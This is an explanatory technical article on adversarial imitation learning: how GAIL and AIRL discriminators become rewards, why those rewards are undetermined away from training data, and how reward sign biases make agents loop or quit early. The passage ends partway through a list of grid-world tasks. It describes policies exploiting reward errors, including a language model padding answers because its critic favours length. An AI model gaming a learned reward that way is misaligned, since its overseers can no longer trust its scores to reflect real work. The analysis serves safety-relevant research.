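# How adversarially learned rewards behave where there is no training data

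## How a discriminator becomes a reward

Adversarial imitation learning methods train a computer system to behave like an expert. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell recordings of the expert from the system's own behaviour, and its output becomes the system's training reward. The best-known version, from 2016, controlled simulated robots. Since 2025, several groups have used the same idea to train large language models.

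The discriminator learns from the expert's recordings and the system's own attempts. It can also score any other situation, including those that are absent or very rare in both sets (the off-data region). Training does not check these scores. Anyone who plans to let such a system act has reason to care how reliable they are and whether their errors tend to favour harmful behaviour.

### Learning a reward instead of writing one

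In reinforcement learning, a policy maps the current state of an environment to an action. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many episodes, learns to heat the room when it is cold.

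That reward takes one line to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that it is not clear how to write a reward for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, because the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

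Demonstrations, meaning recordings of someone doing the task well, can be much easier to obtain. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from them to a reward that explains them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) identifies Google Maps as the largest published application. Its developers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route quality improved by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust describe the method's general appeal as behaviour that stays consistent with human preferences in situations outside a limited set of demonstrations, where the reward has no training data.

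Behavioural cloning takes less computation than learning a reward. It uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Its errors compound, because a small mistake takes the policy to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where its next prediction is worse. A learned reward scores whole courses of action, and the policy trains on the consequences of its own mistakes, so Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, expected this approach to avoid the problem. Their method, GAIL, is the starting point for nearly everything that follows.

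### The adversarial loop

Write D(s,a) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. A value near 1 means "looks like the expert" and a value near 0 means "looks like the policy". GAIL then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits. These are the negatives.
2. Update the discriminator so that D rises on the demonstrations and falls on the negatives.
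3. Turn the updated D into a reward for each pair that the policy visited.
4. Update the policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so that well-rewarded pairs become more frequent.

The discriminator's objective in step 2 is the standard one for a two-class classifier, and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) still states it in this form:

maximise over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s,a))]

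The policy therefore earns reward for pairs that the discriminator misclassifies as the expert's. As the policy improves, crude differences disappear and the discriminator has to detect finer ones. The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In a GAN the generator receives gradients through the discriminator, whereas the policy in GAIL receives only a numerical reward.

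Papers differ in how they label D. Ho and Ermon let D be the probability that the pair came from the *policy*, and had the policy minimise a cost of log D, which is the same as maximising −log(1 − D) under the convention used here. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) wrote their training objective with Ho and Ermon's label and their rewards with the one used here. Anyone who copies a formula from one paper to another should check the label first, because using the wrong one reverses the reward.

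What the loop aims at is a match between two occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. Ho and Ermon showed that, with an unrestricted discriminator, the loop minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the expert's (apart from an optional bonus for randomness). This divergence is zero only when the two measures are identical. The ideal discriminator's output depends only on the ratio of the two measures, which is undefined where both are zero.

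On the more demanding simulated robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data that Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never got past 60%. Kostrikov and colleagues noted that GAIL could learn from as few as 200 expert steps but might need up to 25 million steps of the policy's own experience. The discriminator can therefore have only a few hundred examples of good behaviour, and its examples of bad behaviour are whatever the policy happened to try.

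### Three reward formulas

Step 3 does not specify how to turn D into a reward, but three formulas are common. The table gives each formula's range and its value when the discriminator is nearly sure that a pair came from the policy (D = 0.01), undecided (D = 0.5), and nearly sure that the pair came from the expert (D = 0.99).

| Reward | Range | D = 0.01 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
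| −log(1 − D) | 0 to +∞ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −∞ to +∞ | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |

GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D). AIRL, the method described next, uses log D − log(1 − D), which is the discriminator's logit, or its raw score before conversion to a probability. Kostrikov and colleagues called a third reward, log D, a common choice, but Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) reported in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that they had not seen it in the literature. They still included it in their study of more than 500,000 trained agents.

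All three rewards increase with D, so they rank pairs in the same order, but the size of the difference between two pairs depends on which reward is used. This affects how much harm an error can do. If the discriminator wrongly gives a pair a probability near 1 of being the expert's, −log(1 − D) and the logit can be arbitrarily large, while log D can never exceed zero. The sign of the reward also matters, because it changes whether an agent gains by prolonging an episode or by ending it.

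Some designers cap the reward. Orsini and colleagues tried clipping large values and saw small gains for −log(1 − D) and none for the other two. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, use D itself, which is always between 0 and 1. They chose it because training was more stable, and note that the unbounded logit can make the policy's updates very noisy.

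### AIRL and the structured discriminator

If GAIL succeeds completely, its discriminator ends up at 0.5 for every state and action, since it has nothing left to tell apart. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such a discriminator is useless as a reward for training anything else. Their alternative, AIRL, runs the same loop but fixes the form of the discriminator:

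D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Only f is learned. The term π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of taking the action, which the program computes directly. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp(f)/π(a|s), so the logit is f − log π(a|s). A policy that maximises this logit maximises f plus a bonus for unpredictability. When the policy matches the expert, D is constant at 0.5, but f is still informative because it equals the log-probability that the expert would take the action.

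That is still a poor reward to carry elsewhere, because which action the expert prefers depends on how the training environment responds. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts, where s′ is the next state:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward term and γh(s′) − h(s) is the shaping term. Over a long episode the shaping terms cancel, because each state's h enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The remainder depends on the starting state and not on the actions, so shaping cannot change which policy is best in the training environment. The h term is meant to absorb whatever is specific to that environment, leaving g as a reward that can be used in other environments.

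Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic and both the true reward and g depend only on the state. Rawat and Rust note that the split is only approximate when these conditions don't hold, and that they rarely hold in economic applications.

The name "AIRL" is also used outside the original method. Orsini and colleagues, for example, use "AIRL reward" for the logit of any discriminator, whether or not it has AIRL's structure. They found that adding the log π(a|s) term to the discriminator hurt performance.

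### Scorers for language models

The loop works for language models with little change. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and the scorer gives each response one number.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used it for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". They had only the teacher's text, from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator, often called a critic in this setting, starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score r. Its training loss compares the two answers to one prompt:

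−log σ(r(teacher's answer) − r(student's answer))

where σ is the function that squashes a logit into a probability. The student's reward is r. With GPT-4o as the grader, a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on the main test, against 51.7 for the teacher, though Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o's scores to choose which checkpoint to report.

Later papers vary this setup. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, draw half of the negatives from earlier versions of the student. They worry that a student that has just switched from hallucinated answers to unhelpful refusals will stop supplying hallucinations as negatives, although it could easily produce them again. Bou and colleagues use a language model as the discriminator, which outputs one of two tokens, for "reference" or "generated", and their only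 supervision is reference answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) restricts the discriminator to named properties of a response, so people can inspect the reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a discriminator trained on human demonstrations with an automatic check of correctness.

Two other scorers are far more common in language-model training. A preference reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. It is usually trained with the loss that Chi and colleagues borrowed, but the chosen answer takes the place of the teacher's answer and the rejected answer takes the place of the student's. A prompted LLM judge is an existing language model that grades answers by following a developer's written instructions, so it needs no additional training.

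| Scorer | Positives | Negatives | Updated while the policy trains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Expert's state-action pairs | The policy's own pairs | Yes |
| AIRL | Expert's transitions | The policy's own transitions | Yes |
| GAN-style critic for language models | Teacher's or reference answers | The policy's answers, sometimes earlier ones too | Usually |
| Preference reward model | Answers marked as better | Answers marked as worse | Usually not |
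| Prompted LLM judge | None; it follows instructions | None | No |

The preference reward model and the prompted judge in the last two rows are not discriminators in the same sense as the first three, because neither is trained to tell the policy's output from an expert's. The rejected answers in the reward model's training data may even come from a model other than the policy. The comparison includes both because their weights stay fixed while a policy is optimized to score highly under them. The same is true of a discriminator once its training has stopped, so evidence about one bears on the other.

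The table uses "usually" because there are exceptions. In one of the founding papers on preference learning, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons and refitting the reward model while the policy trained, and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting the model's weaknesses. By contrast, Inverse-RLignment, a 2024 method for language models, trained a discriminator once and then left it fixed.

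### What counts as unsafe

A discriminator's training labels record whether a pair came from the expert, not whether it was dangerous. Here, "unsafe" means behaviour that causes harm or a severe failure in the task. Merely differing from the expert does not make behaviour unsafe. Severe failures include a simulated robot falling over or a robot hand dropping its pen, which end an episode early in some of the tasks that Orsini and colleagues used. A robot that walks upright but swings its arms oddly is only imitating the expert poorly. Similarly, a chat model's answer is merely unlike the teacher's if it is twice as long, but unsafe if it recommends a dangerous dose of a drug.

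A policy can also copy the demonstrations faithfully and still be unsafe. If the human driver in the demonstrations tailgates, a well-trained discriminator will reward a policy that tailgates.

Reward hacking is a separate problem, in which a model gains reward through behaviour that the reward's designers would reject. For example, a model hacks the reward when it pads its answers because the critic gives long answers high scores, but this mostly wastes the reader's time. So if a policy in an experiment earns a high score by behaving unlike an expert, the reward contains an error, but the result is evidence about safety only if the behaviour itself did harm or ruined the task.

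## Why the reward is undetermined where there is no data

The discriminator's objective is a sum with one term for each state-action pair, so we can solve for the ideal output for each pair separately. A pair that neither the expert nor the policy visits has no single ideal output, because its term is zero whatever the discriminator outputs.

### The ideal discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), derived the ideal discriminator for GANs, and the derivation carries over to GAIL. Let p_E and p_π be the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy at one state-action pair, rescaled so that each measure sums to 1 over all pairs. That pair contributes

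p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D)

to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), and solving for D gives the ideal output and its logit:

D* = p_E / (p_E + p_π)

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(p_E / p_π)

If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the policy does, D* is 0.75 and the logit is log 3, or about 1.1. The logit is plus infinity for a pair that only the expert visits (D* = 1) and minus infinity for a pair that only the policy visits (D* = 0).

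If neither visits the pair, both weights are zero. The pair then contributes nothing to the objective whatever D is, and the formula for D* becomes 0/0. In their proof, Goodfellow and colleagues say that the discriminator "does not need to be defined" there. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) states that the ideal discriminator is unique (apart from differences on a set of zero volume) if both densities are positive across the whole input space. That condition fails in the off-data region.

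Other training objectives also leave the reward undetermined where there is no data. A Wasserstein GAN replaces the classifier with a critic, which outputs an unbounded score with a limit on how steeply it can change. Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, proved that the critic's value at any point outside the training samples and the generator's support has no effect on the objective. The pairwise loss that Chi and colleagues used for language models depends only on the scores of the two answers being compared. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change the loss, so it also leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt.

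Rare pairs do have a well-defined ideal output, but the loss hardly enforces it. Suppose the policy matches the expert and each visits some pair once in a million steps, so the ideal logit there is 0. If the discriminator outputs 10 instead, which corresponds to a probability of almost 1 that the pair is the expert's, its total loss rises by about 0.000009, from about 1.39.

The discriminator trains on recorded samples, which leave far more of the space empty than the true occupancy measures do. Ho and Ermon noted that in a large environment, the expert's occupancy measure estimated from a finite set of demonstrations is exactly zero for most state-action pairs. Language models are an extreme case because a few sampled answers per prompt cover almost none of what a model could write, even though every possible answer has positive probability and so lies within the model's support.

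A network still returns a number for every input, including pairs that the training data never visits. If the discriminator instead stores a separate number for each pair in a table, training leaves the entries for unvisited pairs at their initial values. A neural network shares its weights across inputs, so each update on the data also shifts the output elsewhere, by an amount that depends on the architecture. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) analyses this for very wide networks, where the trained output at any input is the initial output plus a weighted sum over the training points. The architecture determines how strongly each training point affects the output at each input. The analysis assumes that the initial output is zero, but an ordinary network starts from random weights, so its initial output remains part of the trained output.

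### Is the output 0.5 everywhere?

The derivation shows that D* is 0.5 where p_E and p_π are equal and positive. Where both are zero, they are also equal, but D* can take any value, so the derivation does not support the claim by Fu and colleagues that GAIL's discriminator ends up at 0.5 everywhere. The abstract of the original GAN paper also has D equal to one half "everywhere", although the proof covers only the supports of the data and generator distributions.

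The expert determines how much narrower the correct statement is. Fu and colleagues model the expert as choosing every action with some positive probability, with better actions exponentially more likely. Such an expert's support includes every state-action pair reachable from the starting states, so with unlimited data the output would be 0.5 throughout the reachable space. With a few hundred recorded steps it would not, because an action that the expert takes once in a billion steps is in the support but almost certainly not in the recordings.

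They are still right that the finished discriminator makes a poor reward for a new policy. It is flat on the pairs that the expert and the old policy visit, so it gives no guidance there. Elsewhere it may be far from flat, but any guidance it gives is arbitrary. AIRL's learned function f is also undetermined where there is no data, because the derivation that equates f with the log-probability of the expert's action does not hold there.

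Real discriminators often don't settle at 0.5 even on the data. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, froze it, and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy rose to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even though the generator trained for 25 passes produced remarkably good images. Han and colleagues attribute such results to the finite training set, because a generator that produces a continuous range of outputs can only approximate a list of separate examples. By their account, a discriminator at convergence gives large values to the training examples and small values to samples far from them. Small values are desirable off the data, and they arise here because the generator keeps supplying imperfect samples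 as negatives.

### When the expert and the policy do not overlap

Arjovsky and Bottou explained the perfect accuracy with a theorem. If the two distributions lie in two compact (closed and bounded) sets that don't touch, then some smooth discriminator outputs exactly 1 on the first set and 0 on the second, and its gradient is zero at every point of both.

The proof constructs a smooth perfect discriminator D. If δ is the distance between the two sets, each set is surrounded with a margin of width δ/3. D is 1 throughout the first enlarged set and 0 throughout the second, and any smooth function can join them. The gradient is zero on the data because D is constant in the margins. The same is true of every smooth perfect discriminator, since D must stay between 0 and 1 and so its gradient must be zero wherever it equals 0 or 1.

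A second version of the theorem allows the sets to cross, as long as they do not line up along a stretch. Each set must be a surface of lower dimension than the input space, like a curve in a plane, and each distribution must be spread continuously over its surface. Under these conditions, the gradient is zero at almost every point of the data.

Arjovsky and Bottou proved that as a GAN's discriminator approaches a perfect one, the generator's gradient shrinks towards zero, which leaves the generator nothing to learn from. A GAIL policy doesn't use this gradient, but it has a similar problem. A perfect discriminator outputs 0 for everything the policy does, so behavior close to the expert's earns the same reward as behavior far from it. Actual discriminators are imperfect, so the policy learns from the differences that remain in the discriminator's output when each round of updates ends.

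The first version of the theorem almost always applies to finite samples of continuous states and actions, even if the policy adds random noise to its actions and may in principle overlap with the expert. Two such samples almost never share a point, and any two finite sets with no point in common meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem shows that a perfect discriminator exists, but not that it is unique. Outside the margins, D can take any values that join smoothly with those inside.

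*Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling* (Pinto and Birmpa, 2026) studies the same situation for a related objective based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When two finite samples share no points, any function that is infinite on the first sample and bounded above on the second is optimal. Capping the discriminator's steepness at some value L keeps the scores finite, because the scores of two points at distance d can then differ by at most L·d. Gradient penalties are a practical way to impose such a cap. The cap constrains a point's score less the farther the point lies from the data, and as L increases, the scores on the first sample grow without limit.

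### Far from the data

For one large family of networks, behavior far from the training data can be derived mathematically. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied classifiers built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

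As an input x is multiplied by a steadily growing number α, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From there on, a discriminator's logit is α(v·x) + b, where the vector v and the constant b no longer change. Unless v·x is zero, the logit tends to plus or minus infinity. The discriminator therefore becomes certain of one class along almost every direction, but the theorem does not determine which.

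The result has conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers all qualify, as do average and max pooling.
- No two classes may have the same linear part in any region. For a discriminator with a single logit, this means that v must not be zero. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement for a trained network.
- The inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot, so the theorem does not directly cover images.

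The theorem doesn't apply to several discriminators whose logits are bounded, though those logits can still be high where they should be low. Ho and Ermon used tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, so their discriminators' logits could not grow indefinitely. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal activations for each input, also keeps the logits bounded. Most large language models use layer normalization or a close variant, so the theorem doesn't apply to critics built from them.

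Hein and colleagues proved that another architecture, the radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored training points, gives the classes roughly equal probabilities far from all of those points. So two classifiers can agree on the training data while one is confident and the other unsure far from that data. Additional training data may not remove this difference. In a two-dimensional illustration by Rashid and colleagues, a network trained to be unsure about a set of outlying examples was unsure just beyond the original data but became confident again farther out.

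Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, trained a GAN on a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters in the plane and mapped the discriminator's score. The score appeared to be high in regions that contained neither real nor generated samples.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an expert holds a cart near position x = 0 and the current policy holds it near x = 1. A discriminator trained on both could learn the linear logit 4(0.5 − x).

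| Position x | Data there | Logit | Reward −log(1 − D) | Reward log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | None | 42 | 42 | almost 0 |
| 0 | Expert's | 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 |
| 1 | Policy's | −2 | 0.13 | −2.13 |
| 10 | None | −38 | almost 0 | −38 |

Where there is data, the discriminator distinguishes the expert from the policy. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is about 2.1 at the expert's position and much lower at the policy's. At x = −10, where there is no data, it is 42, about twenty times its value at the expert's position. The reward log D reduces this error, giving x = −10 only 0.13 more than the expert's position. At x = 10, the reward can instead be far too low, if the designers would have been happy with the cart there.

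Other functions fit the data just as well. The logit 2 − 4|x| equals 4(0.5 − x) at 0 and 1, but at −10 it is −38 instead of 42. A ReLU network can represent either function, and if the data are exactly at 0 and 1, both have the same training loss. The data also barely constrain the slope. Doubling it, which gives 8(0.5 − x), lowers the loss per example only from 0.13 to 0.02 but raises the logit at −10 from 42 to 84.

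A reward extrapolated in a straight line keeps rising past the expert, in the direction away from the policy's current behaviour. If the policy drives faster than the expert, the extrapolated reward favours driving slower and slower, even stopping on a motorway. If the policy drives too slowly, the reward favours speeding.

### Why errors that average zero still matter

The error in a learned reward is the learned reward minus the reward that the designers would have given. Even if errors are negative as often as positive where there is no training data, they can still do harm, because a policy trained to maximize reward doesn't sample them evenly. It moves towards behaviour with a high learned reward, and that behaviour is more likely than other behaviour to have a positive error.

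If 100 unfamiliar behaviours are equally good, and the learned reward for each has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the errors average zero, but the behaviour with the highest learned reward is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. The overrating is about 1.5 with 10 behaviours and about 3.9 with 10,000, so a more thorough search makes it worse. The effect also pulls the policy away from the training data, because errors are larger there. If errors on familiar behaviours were a tenth of the size, the highest-rated of 100 equally good familiar behaviours would be overrated by only about 0.25 on the same scale.

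This selection argument depends on three assumptions. The errors must differ between behaviours, since an error shared by all of them changes no ranking. The unfamiliar behaviours must also not be so much worse than the expert's that a favourable error cannot make up the difference. If they were five standard deviations worse, the best of 100 would usually still lose. Finally, the policy must be able to find the errors, and reinforcement learning rewards only what the policy has tried. Finding them is easier when the reward slopes upwards away from the data. In the cart example, a policy that starts at x = 1 and takes small steps towards higher reward passes the expert at 0 and continues to −10.

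Some of the evidence on whether optimization finds such errors comes from image classifiers. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues raised concerns about adversarial examples, inputs optimized to fool a classifier, which showed that a network can confidently assign a class to an image that has none of the features people would look for. More reassuringly, Santhanam and Grnarova found that a GAN's discriminator consistently scored altered images below the originals, across five attack methods and four datasets. But the attacks were designed to fool a separate classifier and did not try to raise the discriminator's score, which a policy is trained to do. The result suggests that a discriminator can give unfamiliar inputs lower scores when nobody is optimizing against it, but it does not refute the selection argument.

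### What co-training corrects

The main reply to the selection argument is that the discriminator is trained alongside the policy. GAIL updates it on the policy's latest behaviour before using it to score that behaviour. Suppose the policy discovers an overrated region that the expert never visits. Once the policy goes there, p_π is positive and p_E is zero, so the ideal discriminator output is D* = 0. The reward in that region is now determined, and it is very low.

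Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for GANs, this process converges to an exact match with the data. The proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that the generator's distribution improves in sufficiently small steps. They acknowledged that the proof doesn't apply to real networks, because training adjusts the networks' weights rather than the distribution directly. Their own experiments used only one discriminator update per generator update, and they warned against training the generator too much without updating the discriminator.

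The cart example shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose the policy has moved to x = −10, the expert's data are still at 0, and the discriminator is still restricted to a straight line. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, five updates change the logit at −10 from 42 to 32, 22, 12, 1.7 and finally −6.8. For the first three updates, −10 still scores far higher than the expert's position. After the fifth, the line slopes the other way and the overrated region has moved to the opposite side. The logit at x = 10 has risen from −38 to about 10, compared with 1.6 for the expert. Even x = 1, the policy's original mistake, now scores higher than the expert, at 2.4, because the training data no longer contain any negatives there. The capacity assumption matters here because a more flexible network could lower the score at −10 without raising it at 10.

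Small policy steps also help. Ho and Ermon limited how far each update could change the policy to guard against noisy gradients. The limit also gives the discriminator time to adjust before the policy moves far into a region where the reward is wrong.

Even when all of this works, the reward is corrected only after the policy has visited the region. In a simulator, a visit takes some computing time, but a physical robot would have to fall down the stairs before its falls could serve as negative examples. The correction also requires the discriminator to keep training. Once its weights are frozen, the reward in an overrated region stays the same however often a policy visits it.

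## Agents that loop or quit early: the effect of the reward's sign

In the cart example, the reward could be too high on either side of the data, depending on how the discriminator's line happened to slope. Another kind of error has a direction that is predictable before training starts. It comes from the formula that turns D into a reward and from how the program treats the end of an episode, and it appears even if the discriminator is ideal.

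### A detour that outscores the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the error with a task that has three states: s1, s2 and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from s1 to s2 and then to the goal. The policy does the same, except that it goes back from s2 to s1 once before finishing. Half of the expert's steps are s1 → s2 and half are s2 → goal. Of the policy's four steps, two are s1 → s2. Ignoring discounting, these shares give the ideal discriminator and GAIL's reward:

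| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of policy's steps | Ideal D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 → s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| s2 → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| s2 → s1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

(Kostrikov and colleagues print 0.3 and 0.477 for the two positive rewards, which are the same values in base-10 logarithms.) With a discount factor of 0.99, the total rewards are:

Expert's path: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

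Detour: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The step back earns nothing, but it lets the policy collect the reward for s1 → s2 a second time. The only drawback is that the final reward comes two steps later, and discounting reduces it only slightly. The expert's path would have the higher return only if the reward for s1 → s2 were below about 0.022. A policy that went back and forth forever would earn 34.8.

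Updating the discriminator doesn't solve the problem. If the policy learns to copy the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for both of its steps. The expert's path then earns 1.38, while the detour would earn 2.05 even if the step back still earned nothing, so the reward encourages the policy to stop copying the expert. If the policy instead loops forever, the step s1 → s2 still makes up half of its behaviour, so D stays at 0.5 there. Since this policy never finishes, the ideal reward for finishing is infinite, but a real discriminator gives a finite reward. That reward would have to exceed 34.5 to make finishing better than looping, which requires D to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1.

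### Survival bias and termination bias

Most programs treat the reward after an episode ends as zero. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step therefore adds c × T to the undiscounted total for an episode of T steps. If all episodes have the same length, this doesn't change how policies rank. If the policy can affect the length, a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones, whatever the agent does in them.

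Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias. They show that survival bias can arise even with a perfect discriminator, which gives a reward R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step before the goal, an agent can finish and collect R, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions forever and collect γR/(1 − γ²). Looping is worth at least as much as finishing when γ is 0.618 or more, and about 50 times as much at the usual value of 0.99.

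The reward log D is never positive, so it produces termination bias. Suppose an agent would get D = 0.2 at every step if it carried on. Its reward would be −1.6 per step, or about −102 over the next hundred steps after discounting. If it crashed and the episode ended at once, its reward would be only −6.9, even with D = 0.001. Crashing therefore gives the higher return, even though the discriminator correctly scores it as something the expert would almost never do.

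AIRL's reward, the logit of the discriminator's output D, tends to be negative early in training because an untrained policy is easy to tell from the expert, so D is usually below 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents at this stage commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) report the same behavior in simulated drivers, whose episodes end when they collide or leave the road.

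Whether the bias favours unsafe behaviour depends on what ends an episode. If episodes end only in failures, such as falls, an always-positive reward encourages the agent to stay upright, and an always-negative one encourages it to fall. If only success ends the episode, the positive reward makes the agent put off finishing and the negative one makes it hurry. Designers know the reward formula and the ending conditions in advance, so they can predict the direction of the bias without knowing how the network extrapolates. The bias doesn't arise in language models when the scorer rates each complete response once, because every episode then has exactly one action.

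### Giving the end of an episode its own reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' method, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), removes the assumption that nothing after the end counts. When an episode ends, the program moves the agent to an extra "absorbing" state, which leads only to itself. An additional input to the discriminator is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, and all the other inputs are 0. The program adds the state to the demonstrations as well as to the policy's episodes, so the discriminator can learn a reward for it from both. The return from the final step T becomes

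r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) + γ² r(absorbing) + …

Every episode now continues forever, so an agent can no longer gain reward merely by lasting longer. If the policy matches the expert in the three-state task, D is 0.5 at every step, including those in the absorbing state, and the expert's path has a discounted return of 0.693/(1 − 0.99) = 69.3. A detour replaces one of those rewards with zero, which lowers the return to 68.6. The detour would have a higher return than the expert's path only if the discriminator gave the step back a D above 0.5. The fix removes the error caused by episode endings, but the discriminator could still extrapolate to such a value, because neither the expert nor the policy now takes that step.

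The extra terms sum to γ r(absorbing)/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly was much less stable than learning the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023), a related imitation method, does use a closed form, and *RAPID* (2025) applies LS-IQ with absorbing states to fast drone flight. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) also uses an absorbing state, triggered when a simulated robot arm completes its task.

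Kostrikov and colleagues tested the fix on a simulated arm that had to reach one of three blocks, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With GAIL's reward and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

### Good scores with no demonstrations

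In tasks where long episodes are good, the same bias can make an algorithm look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input and trained a policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The reward was then 0.693 per step, whatever the robot did. The policy learned to stay upright without any demonstrations. It reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

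The large study by Orsini and colleagues suggests that this bias affects ordinary training too. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better on these tasks than the other formulas, but adding one removed the advantage. Orsini and colleagues concluded that the bias had driven much of the learning.

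Different implementations of the same algorithm can be biased in opposite directions. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) built two small tests in which an agent can alternate between two states for up to ten steps or leave early. Every state is worth +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Three public implementations of GAIL were trained on optimal demonstrations for each test. Two matched the expert when long episodes were good and did worse than random when they were bad. The third had the opposite pattern. Even with perfect data on a trivial problem, each implementation succeeded only where its built-in bias suited the task.

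The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, argues that an algorithm can solve many popular benchmarks by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. It adds that absorbing states don't remove this information leak, because they only let all algorithms exploit it equally. By default, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on variable-length episodes.

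### Neutral rewards

Jena and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy that leaves the environment unchanged. They used a "neutral" reward, one that takes both signs, so that wrong actions get a negative reward and right ones a positive reward. They chose the logit. They repeated the calculation for the perfect discriminator, with −R in place of 0 for a wrong action. One step before the goal, finishing returns R and endless alternation returns −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is better for every discount factor. Finishing is also better than ending the episode early with a wrong action, because that action's reward is −R instead of R.

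They then trained agents on five small grid worlds:

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal.
- In DoorKey, it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door.
- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success.
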